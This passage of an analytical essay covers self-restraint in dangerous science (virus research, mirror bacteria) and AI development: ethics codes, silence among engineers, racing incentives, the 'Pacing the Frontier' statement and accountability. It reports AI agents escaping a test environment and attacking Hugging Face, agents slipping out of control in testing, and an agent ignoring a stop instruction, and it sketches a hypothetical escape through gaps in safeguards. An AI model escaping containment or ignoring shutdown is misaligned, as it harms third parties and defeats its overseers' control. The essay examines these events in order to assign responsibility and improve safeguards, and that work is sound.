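The new policy has not ended the dispute. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and all 40 remain suspended under the new policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad wording would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

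The policy is hard to apply partly because it defines the forbidden work by its consequences. Officials must also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so two reviewers could read the same proposal and reach opposite conclusions. A list of forbidden experiments would be clearer, but it would not cover dangers its writers had not imagined.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while barely triggering their immune systems, and that the viruses and predators that normally kill bacteria might not attack it.

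The evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is indirect, since none exist. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably provoke antibodies. They add that *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could probably find food. The chemist David Perrin disagrees about the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and argues that several common antibiotics would still work. Researchers can test much of this without building a mirror bacterium, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such tests.

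Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. One was Kate Adamala, who had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first. Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* traces part of the investigation to an outside grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which began funding biosecurity research on the subject in 2019.

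The group proposed that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. It also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. The proposal would leave chemists free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

Enforcement so far has come mostly from funders. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at mirror life, whereas Britain's main public funder only added the subject to its guidance on misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had declared one. The funding ban in the American policy of July 2026 includes the creation of mirror organisms.

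No research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, though governments in America, China and Europe previously funded related projects. But *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the capability ten to thirty years away, so the norm has not yet been tested on anyone who could succeed. Commercial pressure may also grow. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the biologist John Glass imagines a drug company promising that its mirror life is safely contained and asking the public to trust it.

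Scientists are already arguing about the steps that lead to a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 and a founder of a company that explores mirror molecules, told BBC Science Focus that nobody should draw the line just before the final bad outcome, because then even a small violation puts the world at risk.

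### What separates success from failure

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI. The entries are judgements, and the ones on commercial stakes describe the time when scientists proposed each rule.

| Case | Number of actors | Commercial stakes | Clarity of the harmful mechanism | Ease of detecting a breach | Safer alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | A few laboratories | Moderate: hopes of nuclear power | Clear, but feasibility disputed | Easy for publication, hard for secret work | Private exchange of results |
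| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories, soon many more | Low, but soon high | Vague | Moderate: colleagues and funders knew of most work | Good: weakened bacteria and containment |
| Dangerous virus experiments | A few specialised laboratories | Low | Clear, but probability disputed | Hard before publication | Disputed |
| Mirror bacteria | None known to be trying | Low | Fairly clear, but immune evasion disputed | Hard in a secret laboratory | Good: chemists can make mirror molecules |
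| Frontier AI | A few leading companies, many followers | Very high | Clear for cyberattacks, disputed for loss of control | Easy for public release, hard for internal work | Partial: narrower or restricted systems |

Knowing how a disaster would happen does not seem to make scientists agree. Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium although they could hardly say how a disaster would happen, while virologists know how a pandemic would start and are still divided. Having few actors is not enough either, since a single team in Paris defeated the 1939 plan.

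How much scientists had to give up explains more of the difference between these cases. In 1974, biologists gave up two kinds of experiment for a limited time, with a conference planned. Opponents of mirror life are asking people not to build something that has few uses, and chemists can already make the useful molecules in other ways. The French physicists, by contrast, thought they might lose the credit for their discovery and the money to develop it. Virologists who make flu more transmissible would have to give up a whole line of research. Their critics say that studying individual viral proteins would often serve as well, but the virologists disagree.

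It also helps if the people who can do the dangerous work propose the limit. Boyer and Cohen were restricting their own technique, and Adamala had given up one of her own goals. Joliot-Curie, by contrast, had no part in making the plan he received.

The two attempts to keep fission secret offer the closest comparison, because they involved the same field and many of the same people. In 1940 the request came from a respected institution, and Breit offered a better assurance that authors would get credit for their work. But the war had also made physicists much more willing to cooperate. It had already stopped French and British laboratories from publishing, so the Americans needed only one another's agreement. Nobody can tell how well Breit's arrangements would have worked in peacetime.

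Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. Even if each of the table's five features could only be present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and the cases cover at most four. These cases are also famous, and historians may have overlooked agreements that worked quietly or proposals that failed at once. The cases also do not establish that fear restrained people. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be sued after an accident, and many of the scientists wanted to avoid stricter laws. Finally, obedience to a rule does not show that the rule prevented harm. The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments may have prevented none, because the technique proved safer than its inventors had feared.

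### Which conditions AI development meets

AI development most clearly resembles the successful cases in that few companies work at the frontier and insiders are willing to raise the alarm. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so, as Berg and his colleagues did in 1974. But Berg and his colleagues ran their own laboratories and could stop their own experiments, whereas most AI engineers cannot stop a training run.

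The commercial stakes in frontier AI are far higher than they were in any of the four cases when scientists proposed the rule, and competition makes restraint expensive for each company. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of NIH. Scientists who wanted public grants had to follow the recombinant DNA guidelines, but frontier developers raise most of their money from investors and customers. The American virus policy likewise cannot stop a privately funded laboratory.

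A limit on releasing models is easier to monitor than a limit on training them. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but outsiders may not know which models it has trained or how its staff use them. However, a limit on release does nothing about dangers that arise inside the company.

The case of mirror life also depends on chemists being able to make useful mirror molecules without making mirror bacteria. AI developers often cannot separate the useful from the dangerous in this way. A general-purpose model's knowledge of biology may help one person design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Developers could more easily agree not to build an agent that copies itself onto strangers' computers, because few legitimate customers need one. AI that automates AI research is more like the mirror ribosome, since it is valuable in itself and brings the feared outcome closer. Oehm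 would advise drawing the line well before the danger, but according to Amodei, AI systems across the industry have already begun to help design their successors.

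## What stops AI engineers and companies from acting on a shared fear

An AI engineer who thinks her company's next model is dangerous usually cannot stop the training run, but professional associations have told engineers like her what to do. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), computing professionals must report any sign that a system might cause harm, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. They must take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Under the code, an engineer's own ethical judgment "should be the final guide" in deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

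IEEE, an international association of electrical and electronic engineers, requires members to put public safety first, disclose dangers promptly and not retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, requires an engineer to notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" if someone overrules her and this endangers life or property.

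The professional codes' rules on reporting are clear enough to follow, but the codes are less helpful about whether to build a dangerous system at all. Frontier developers already test their models repeatedly, so they could satisfy the ACM's rule on deployment without slowing down. The penalty for breaking the code is also light. The ACM treats a violation as inconsistent with membership, but Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that software engineers need no licence and that neither the ACM nor IEEE controls who practises. An engineer could therefore keep working after the ACM expelled her.

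### Whether reading a code changes decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most of them taken from developers' questions on an online forum. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations.

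One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an official test. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write software to evade a test. Half of those 42 had seen the code of ethics and half had not.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, not what they did, and it offered only two actions and an "unsure" option. With only about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points or more, so it might have missed a modest effect of the code. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to behave well. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, while others found no effect.

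Knowing about a real disaster may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may be more cautious to begin with, but the result fits Jonas's advice to picture a harm in detail.

Volkswagen's engineers knew about the problem, and some objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. By 2017 the scandal had cost the company $30 billion, and the extra pollution had caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States.

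Later research also found a gap between approving of ethics and acting on it. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. All six thought considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but all answered "no" when asked whether they did so in their development practices. One of them, who worked on healthcare software, said that strict regulations made his team think about ethics less, because the rules had already settled most of it. This does little harm where the rules are good, but frontier AI has few such rules. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites research showing that codes of ethics often give too little practical guidance. Companies can then use ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything.

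### Concern without influence

At the University of Manchester, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. In every interview they found what they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers knew about the harms and cared about them but could seldom influence the outcome. One participant thought that "all of the concerns are valid" but that "none of them get raised". The study identifies five causes:

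- *Fragmented responsibility.* Engineers who work far from the users of a product do not see whom it harms. Someone who speeds up the training software may never learn what the finished model did.
- *Compliance in place of judgment.* Companies hand ethics over to tools and checklists, so an engineer who has ticked every box may think she has done her part.
- *Misaligned incentives.* Leaders reward speed more than rigour.
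- *Financial pressure.* Commercial demands wear down people's ethical motivation over time.
- *Missing skills.* Companies ask engineers to make ethical judgments without training them to do so.

Collins and her colleagues conclude that more ethics training will not solve the problem. Training could teach missing skills, but an engineer who has learned to recognise a danger still needs someone to listen. Interviews can show how people lose influence but not how often it happens. Also, not all of these engineers worked on frontier AI.

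An earlier study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), found similar obstacles for people whose job was to raise ethical problems. It drew on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams often said they would be happy to help, but companies organised their work around launches, so a safeguard that might delay one was easy to drop. Managers measured success in numbers, and the ethics staff could rarely put a number on a harm that had not happened. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who kept raising problems did so at their own risk. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed those with the least freedom to speak.

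Pressure to keep quiet can be mild. In *Power and Play* (2024), a study of how teams discuss AI ethics, one participant thought she needed a "significant enough concern" before starting a conversation. Another had heard from someone close to her that she complained too much, and now saved her disagreements for the subjects she cared about most. Her strategy is understandable, but early signs of a serious danger are often minor. For example, an engineer might not think it worth arguing about an AI agent that ignored a single instruction to stop.

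A survey by Movchan Agency suggests that this kind of silence is common. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing company shares. The 82 percent figure probably overstates silence about safety, because it would also include someone who once let an exaggerated accuracy claim pass. People who regretted keeping quiet may also have been more willing to answer. Even half that figure would mean that managers often make decisions without hearing what their staff know.

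Official reporting channels do not necessarily reassure employees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can report a possible violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25 percent for its speak-up culture because the framework does not guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. Whistleblower laws may offer some protection, but an engineer has to know about them and trust them.

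Silence also misleads colleagues. If ten engineers in a meeting are worried and none of them speaks, each may conclude that the other nine are calm, leaving the group with a shared fear but no norm.

### Why companies abandon AI projects

Companies do stop AI projects, but often for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed 160 academic papers, news reports and other sources and sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, objections from staff or outsiders, technical problems, changes in the organisation, lack of resources, and legal worries. Possible reasons in these groups range from poor data and high computing costs to customers who did not want the product. They then examined cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and found that many organisations had stopped for reasons other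 than the ethical risks that responsible AI researchers tend to emphasise.

This suggests that an engineer may persuade her managers more easily by predicting lawsuits than by appealing to conscience, and that people who want restraint should try to change costs and legal risks as well as attitudes. But the study covers AI of every kind, including ordinary business software that never worked. A frontier developer with plenty of money and a model that works well has fewer of these reasons to stop. Stated reasons can also mislead, since a manager with moral doubts about a project may find it easier to cite cost when cancelling it.

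### When racing pays

Executives have more power than engineers, but competition limits them too. A company that cares only about its own interests does better by racing if

private advantage > added chance of catastrophe × the company's own loss

Suppose two companies could each race to automate AI research or hold back. If only one races, it takes $30 billion of business from the other. If both race, neither gains anything. Each company values its own loss in a catastrophe, including the lives of its owners and staff, at $1 trillion. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both hold back, 5 percent if one races and 6 percent if both do. The second company adds only one percentage point because it would mostly build what the first is already building.

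A company that races while its rival holds back gains $30 billion but adds 5 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $50 billion, so it should hold back. If the rival races, the company can avoid losing $30 billion by racing too, and this adds only 1 percentage point of risk, an expected loss of $10 billion, so it should race. The table gives one company's expected result in billions of dollars.

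| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 0 | −80 |
| Company races | −20 | −60 |

If both companies race, each is $60 billion worse off than if both had held back. More fear would not necessarily help. If both companies doubled every probability estimate, joining a race would add 2 percentage points of risk, or $20 billion in expected losses, which is still less than $30 billion. A developer who is sincerely afraid and calculates correctly can therefore still choose to race.

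This result depends on assuming that a second company adds very little danger. Suppose instead that each company that races has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The second company would then add 4.75 percentage points of risk, or $47.5 billion in expected losses, and a frightened company would hold back even if its rival raced. An executive who says "someone else would build it anyway" therefore needs to explain why the two companies' risks overlap so much. Both companies might well discover the same dangerous capability, but each could also cause a separate accident.

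The formula also leaves out losses to everyone else. If the rest of the world would lose $100 trillion, joining the race imposes an expected loss of $1 trillion on other people to gain $30 billion. A developer who accepted a duty to protect the public would have to count that loss.

### What common knowledge can change

In the example, each company does best by doing whatever its rival does. Holding back saves $20 billion if the rival also holds back and costs $20 billion if the rival races. A company should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

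Suppose the chief executives of two AI companies are both frightened, but each believes the other is not. Each expects the other to race, so both race. A private conversation may not solve this, because each also has to believe that the other expects restraint in return. They need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public statement that both have signed can create it at once. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* that it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need to coordinate.

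Common knowledge of fear won't stop companies from racing if the prize is too large. If racing alone brought in $80 billion instead of $30 billion, it would be worth the $50 billion of added risk even against a rival that held back. Both companies would race even though each knew that the other was afraid and would prefer a joint halt. Stopping them would require a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than $30 billion for racing.

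Nor is it enough if the companies cannot see what the other is doing. Two executives may know that both are afraid and still suspect each other of training a model in secret. With more companies, each also needs more trust. If restraint makes sense only when all four competitors hold back, and a company is 80 percent confident in each of them independently, the chance that all four will do so is

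0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent

A single competitor that does not share the fear can undermine the others' restraint, as Joliot-Curie's team did in 1939. If everyone says they are afraid but nobody slows down, people may learn that fear does not stop anyone.

### One optimist among five

Even developers who ignored profit and cared only about the public could take too much risk. Suppose five companies could each carry out the same project, which is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

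1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

With ten companies it would be about 89 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Even if each company is fairly careful, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

The companies could reduce the danger by agreeing to go ahead only if at least three of the five judged the project safe. The chance of wrongly going ahead would then fall to about 6 percent. Giving each company a veto would reduce it further, to 0.03 percent, but would make it easier to block a safe project. If each company had a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one blocked it.

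The 67 percent figure depends on the companies making their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 20 percent. A vote would then help little, because companies that had made the same mistake would vote the same way. They would do better to look for new evidence.

If a company is the only one that thinks a project is safe, it should compare test results with the others before it acts. Its position is like that of the friends in Christensen's example, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill, get different answers, and so each have reason to doubt their own arithmetic.

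Employees who consider leaking information face the same problem. If each of 1,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly deciding that the public would benefit from a dangerous technical secret, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 63 percent. An engineer can usually avoid this by reporting the danger to people who can act on it instead of publishing the secret. The ACM also warns that misguided reports can do harm and tells members to assess the situation carefully before making one.

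### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

By late July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) put the number at nearly 1,400 in September. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had already described a report commissioned by the American government that found significant concern among staff at leading companies. But the 2026 signatories included senior people from fierce competitors, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

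The statement warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its only request is that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is less than the call to regulate AI and slow it down that Gold and colleagues describe.

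The statement does not specify what would justify a slowdown, how long one should last, who would decide or what the tools would be. It sets no deadline, and the signatories do not promise to act themselves if the government refuses or their employers carry on. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, says that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later, with a third party to support it.

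The statement meets only one requirement of a shared standard, which is that people accept it. Nobody could use it to decide whether to start a training run, and no action would violate it.

The statement's request is still sensible. In the race example, companies that know about each other's fear may still be unable to check whether the others are holding back. Verification tools could remove that obstacle, but they would not be enough on their own if the commercial prize were very large. The statement also makes public that many insiders are worried and that their companies feel unable to act alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A competitor who reads this learns that Gao is afraid, but gets no reason to expect OpenAI to hold back.

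Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. They could begin with modest steps, such as agreeing on how an outsider would verify that a training run had stopped.

### How executives and the government responded

Company leaders were broadly sympathetic, and Amodei signed the statement. Altman said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society would have time to adapt to the models' new capabilities. After an employee's resignation drew attention to the subject in September, Anthropic called for "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" on pacing the release of powerful models. The word "lawful" presumably refers to competition law, which can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

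Within days, Amodei and Altman had both backed slower development, but these responses are less similar than they look. The employees had asked about automated research, while Altman spoke of pacing development. Anthropic's September statement concerned only releases, and limiting those would not limit research inside a company.

The American government was already restricting some models when the statement appeared. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These cases show that a government can hold back a release quickly. But officials acted case by case, with few rules and little transparency, so companies could not easily predict how officials would treat the next model.

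The White House was also moving toward a voluntary system for reviewing certain models before launch, under a presidential order issued in June, before the employees published their statement. The order provided for keeping many of the system's standards secret, and engineers would struggle to hold one another to standards they could not read. Reviewing individual launches is also a different task from pacing automated research across several countries. The White House accord of September 29 was voluntary too.

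Opponents of regulation often argue that slowing down would hand the lead to China. In the race example, this means that one competitor will race whatever American companies do. If they are right, common knowledge among Americans will not be enough, so the employees had good reason to ask for an international effort. Some experts would model it on nuclear arms control, in which each side limits itself and checks the other. But the claim that China will race regardless needs evidence. Gold and colleagues point out that China does regulate AI, for example by requiring companies to label AI-generated content, although it has resisted rules strict enough to prevent the dangers that American researchers describe.

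### Staying or resigning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher who had stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at under 10 percent. He said that Anthropic had good intentions but no plan for avoiding a superintelligence that people could not control. He later added that, according to the company's risk report, present systems had little chance of gaining such power.

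People who stay can argue that they do more good inside the company. They see evidence that outsiders do not, and they can work on safeguards or object to a reckless decision before it takes effect. Hubinger's reply also shows that an employee can publicly criticise his company's preparations, at least if he is senior enough. If everyone who worried about safety left, the remaining staff would be less likely to delay a release. And if the company could quickly hire someone equally skilled, a resignation might not slow it down.

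Careful companies often defend joining the race with the same argument on a larger scale. In the race example, every company that joins adds to the risk, so the defence works only if the careful company reduces the danger more than it increases it by speeding up the competition. It might do this by discovering safety methods that its competitors copy.

People who resign can reply that they should not help to impose a risk they consider unacceptable, even if somebody else will take their place. Most people would not accept "another driver would have done it" as an excuse from a getaway driver. A resignation is also more convincing than a signature, because a researcher who gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares has shown that the fear matters to them. They can then speak more freely, subject to any agreement they have signed.

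Staying can also change a person's judgment. The Manchester interviews suggest that commercial pressure gradually wears down engineers' moral motivation, so an engineer who plans to object once problems become serious may come to see fewer problems as serious. Her employer may also cite worried staff like her as proof that it is responsible.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and then started a company that competes with it. Their departure may have reduced the danger if Anthropic's safety research has made other companies more careful, or it may have sped up the race if its main effect was to add a strong competitor. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed.

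An engineer who tests whether agents can escape containment has a better case for staying than one who makes automated AI research faster, because the second contributes directly to what she fears. Money also affects who can afford to leave. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes teaching students what may happen if they object to a task. A manager may tell them to get on with it and threaten to dismiss them if they persist, which may be enough to silence someone with a mortgage and a family. That person is less free to object or leave than a colleague with large savings, and it would be unfair to judge the two alike.

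One resignation rarely stops a project, but a few hundred at once might. An employee who quits alone therefore sacrifices a lot and achieves little, and companies face a similar problem. Employees could each promise to quit, or to refuse a particular task, if a stated number of colleagues did the same. Nobody would have to go first, and the company would know in advance what it stood to lose. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no promise of this kind.

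An engineer who decides to stay can at least make her reasons testable. She can write down what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model after its staff failed to shut it down in a drill, and give the note to a colleague she trusts. If that happens and she finds a new reason to stay, the colleague can ask her why.

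## Assigning accountability once a norm exists

The colleague who keeps an engineer's note can ask her why she stayed, but can do little if her answer is bad. Accountability also requires someone who can impose consequences, such as a court, regulator or employer. To impose them fairly, they usually have to work out who deserves blame.

### When someone deserves blame

People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they contributed to it, knew or should have known it might happen, had enough control to act differently, and broke a norm that applied to them. Suppose a technician props open the door of a virus laboratory and a visitor falls ill. She is not to blame if the visitor caught the illness on a train, if her manager had convincingly assured her the freezers were empty, or if a gunman made her open the door. She has a partial excuse if every laboratory props its doors open and nobody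 has objected.

Without a shared standard, a developer who released a dangerous model can reply that competitors did the same and that nobody had said where the limit was. A shared standard takes away the second excuse.

Blame applies to past harm, whereas forward-looking responsibility is a duty to act. For example, a new safety lead who inherits a faulty monitoring system has a duty to fix it, even though she is not to blame for the fault. The Delphi experts gave developers and governments high ratings, but those ratings did not separate blame from forward-looking responsibility, so they do not establish whom to blame after a disaster.

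### A stated fear as evidence of knowledge

A developer who has publicly named a danger cannot easily call it unforeseeable. California is now using this argument against OpenAI. In July 2026, hundreds of the company's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state sued in November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it knew its models behaved unpredictably and failed to follow its own policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

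No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That complaint may be fair, but the danger looks more foreseeable if every major lab has identified it.

Four advocacy groups sued five companies in the same month. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length and includes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly".

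Such general warnings do not show that the speaker foresaw a specific failure. A motorist who says that cars kill people has not foreseen that her own brakes will fail, but she has if a mechanic has just shown her the worn pads. Amodei's 25 percent estimate is about AI in general, so it resembles the remark about cars. Bonta makes a more damaging allegation, that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. However, courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so public warnings are still some evidence of foreseeability.

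A stated fear can also make a developer's fault worse. Someone who never thought about a danger may be negligent, but someone who recognised it and went ahead without good reason may be reckless, which lawyers and philosophers treat as more serious. This seems to punish honesty, since two companies could run the same test and only the one that had admitted its worries would look reckless. But the quieter company should have known about the danger too, especially since its competitor had announced it. One developer's candour therefore makes it harder for the whole industry to plead ignorance. Jonas's duty to imagine also weakens that excuse, because a team that never asked how its test could go wrong is at fault for not asking.

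### Why companies may stop writing their fears down

If an engineer writes "I think the test network leaks," her message may become evidence in a future trial. Her company could respond by fixing the network, or by telling her to raise such concerns by phone. If companies choose phone calls, courts lose evidence and colleagues on other teams never read the warning. This would worsen the silence that AI workers already report in meetings.

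Securities law, by contrast, encourages disclosure, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). But a company protects itself best by listing every danger its lawyers can think of. Anthropic's list also includes losing key staff, and a reader cannot tell from such a list which dangers worry the engineers most.

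Lawmakers can also make it safer to admit problems. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, partly so that owners will not be afraid to make repairs. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does something similar for AI companies. They send the state's emergency office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, and the office keeps the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Companies may write more honestly if their summaries are confidential, but the public then has to trust the office to understand the summaries and act on them.

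### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. AI companies have the same problem. Suppose one engineer removes a model's safeguards so that testers can measure its full abilities. Another leaves an internet connection open for software updates. A third sets the alarm to ignore brief connections because it kept going off at night, and a manager moves the test forward by a week. The agents then escape. Each person did something fairly ordinary without knowing what the others had done, so no individual had all the information needed to prevent the escape, even though the company as a whole did.

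Some philosophers reply that each person's blame need not shrink as more people share it. If three people push a stranger's car off a cliff, each can be fully to blame. That is right when people know what they are doing together, but the three engineers did not know this.

Another approach is to blame the company itself, since it has procedures for collecting information and making decisions, and can change them. Courts already treat companies as able to break the law. But shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while a manager who rushed a test may keep her job.

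A company can avoid much of the problem by assigning duties in advance. If somebody's job is to know about every change to the test network, that person cannot plead ignorance of the open connection. If the company gave nobody that job, its executives are to blame for the omission. This reply is the most useful of the three because it also makes the accident less likely.

### The responsibility gap

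In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". The makers of an ordinary machine decide how it will behave, so they can be held responsible for it. But nobody can fully predict or control what a learning machine will do after training, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame its makers, and no one else is better placed to take responsibility. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

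Critics answer that developers who know a system is unpredictable know enough to take precautions, just as a zookeeper who cannot predict what a tiger will do can still lock its cage. Developers decide whether agents can reach the internet, how many to run, and who monitors them. Bonta relies on this reasoning when he accuses OpenAI of testing models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment.

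A legislature can also separate blame from payment by making developers compensate victims even when nobody was at fault. Sometimes blaming nobody is the right result. If a well-tested medicine has a rare side effect that no one could have expected, the victim deserves help even though there may be nobody to condemn. Companies have a motive to describe ordinary carelessness as unforeseeable harm, so they should have to show what they did to look for the danger.

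Blaming the AI system would not help much, because it has no money to pay victims, and retraining it is more like a repair than a punishment. A true responsibility gap remains where a careful developer could not have anticipated the type of harm, but it is much smaller than the one Matthias described, and each incident makes it smaller. For example, since July 2026, no frontier developer can credibly say it never imagined agents escaping from a test.

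### Five people and one test

Suppose a company plans to run 500 experimental agents on a closed network over a weekend, without their usual safeguards. On Thursday, an engineer notices in the records that an agent in an earlier test reached an outside website. The duties might be divided as follows.

| Person | Duty | Clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Report the record in writing that day | Ignoring or deleting it |
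| Safety lead | Find out how the agent got out, and stop the test until she knows | Approving the test without an answer |
| Chief executive | Give the safety lead power to stop tests, and protect her when she uses it | Overruling her without new evidence |
| Board | Hear from the safety lead directly, and decide in advance who may overrule her | Never asking about escapes |
| Regulator | Collect reports of escapes, inspect the company and warn others | Receiving a report and doing nothing |

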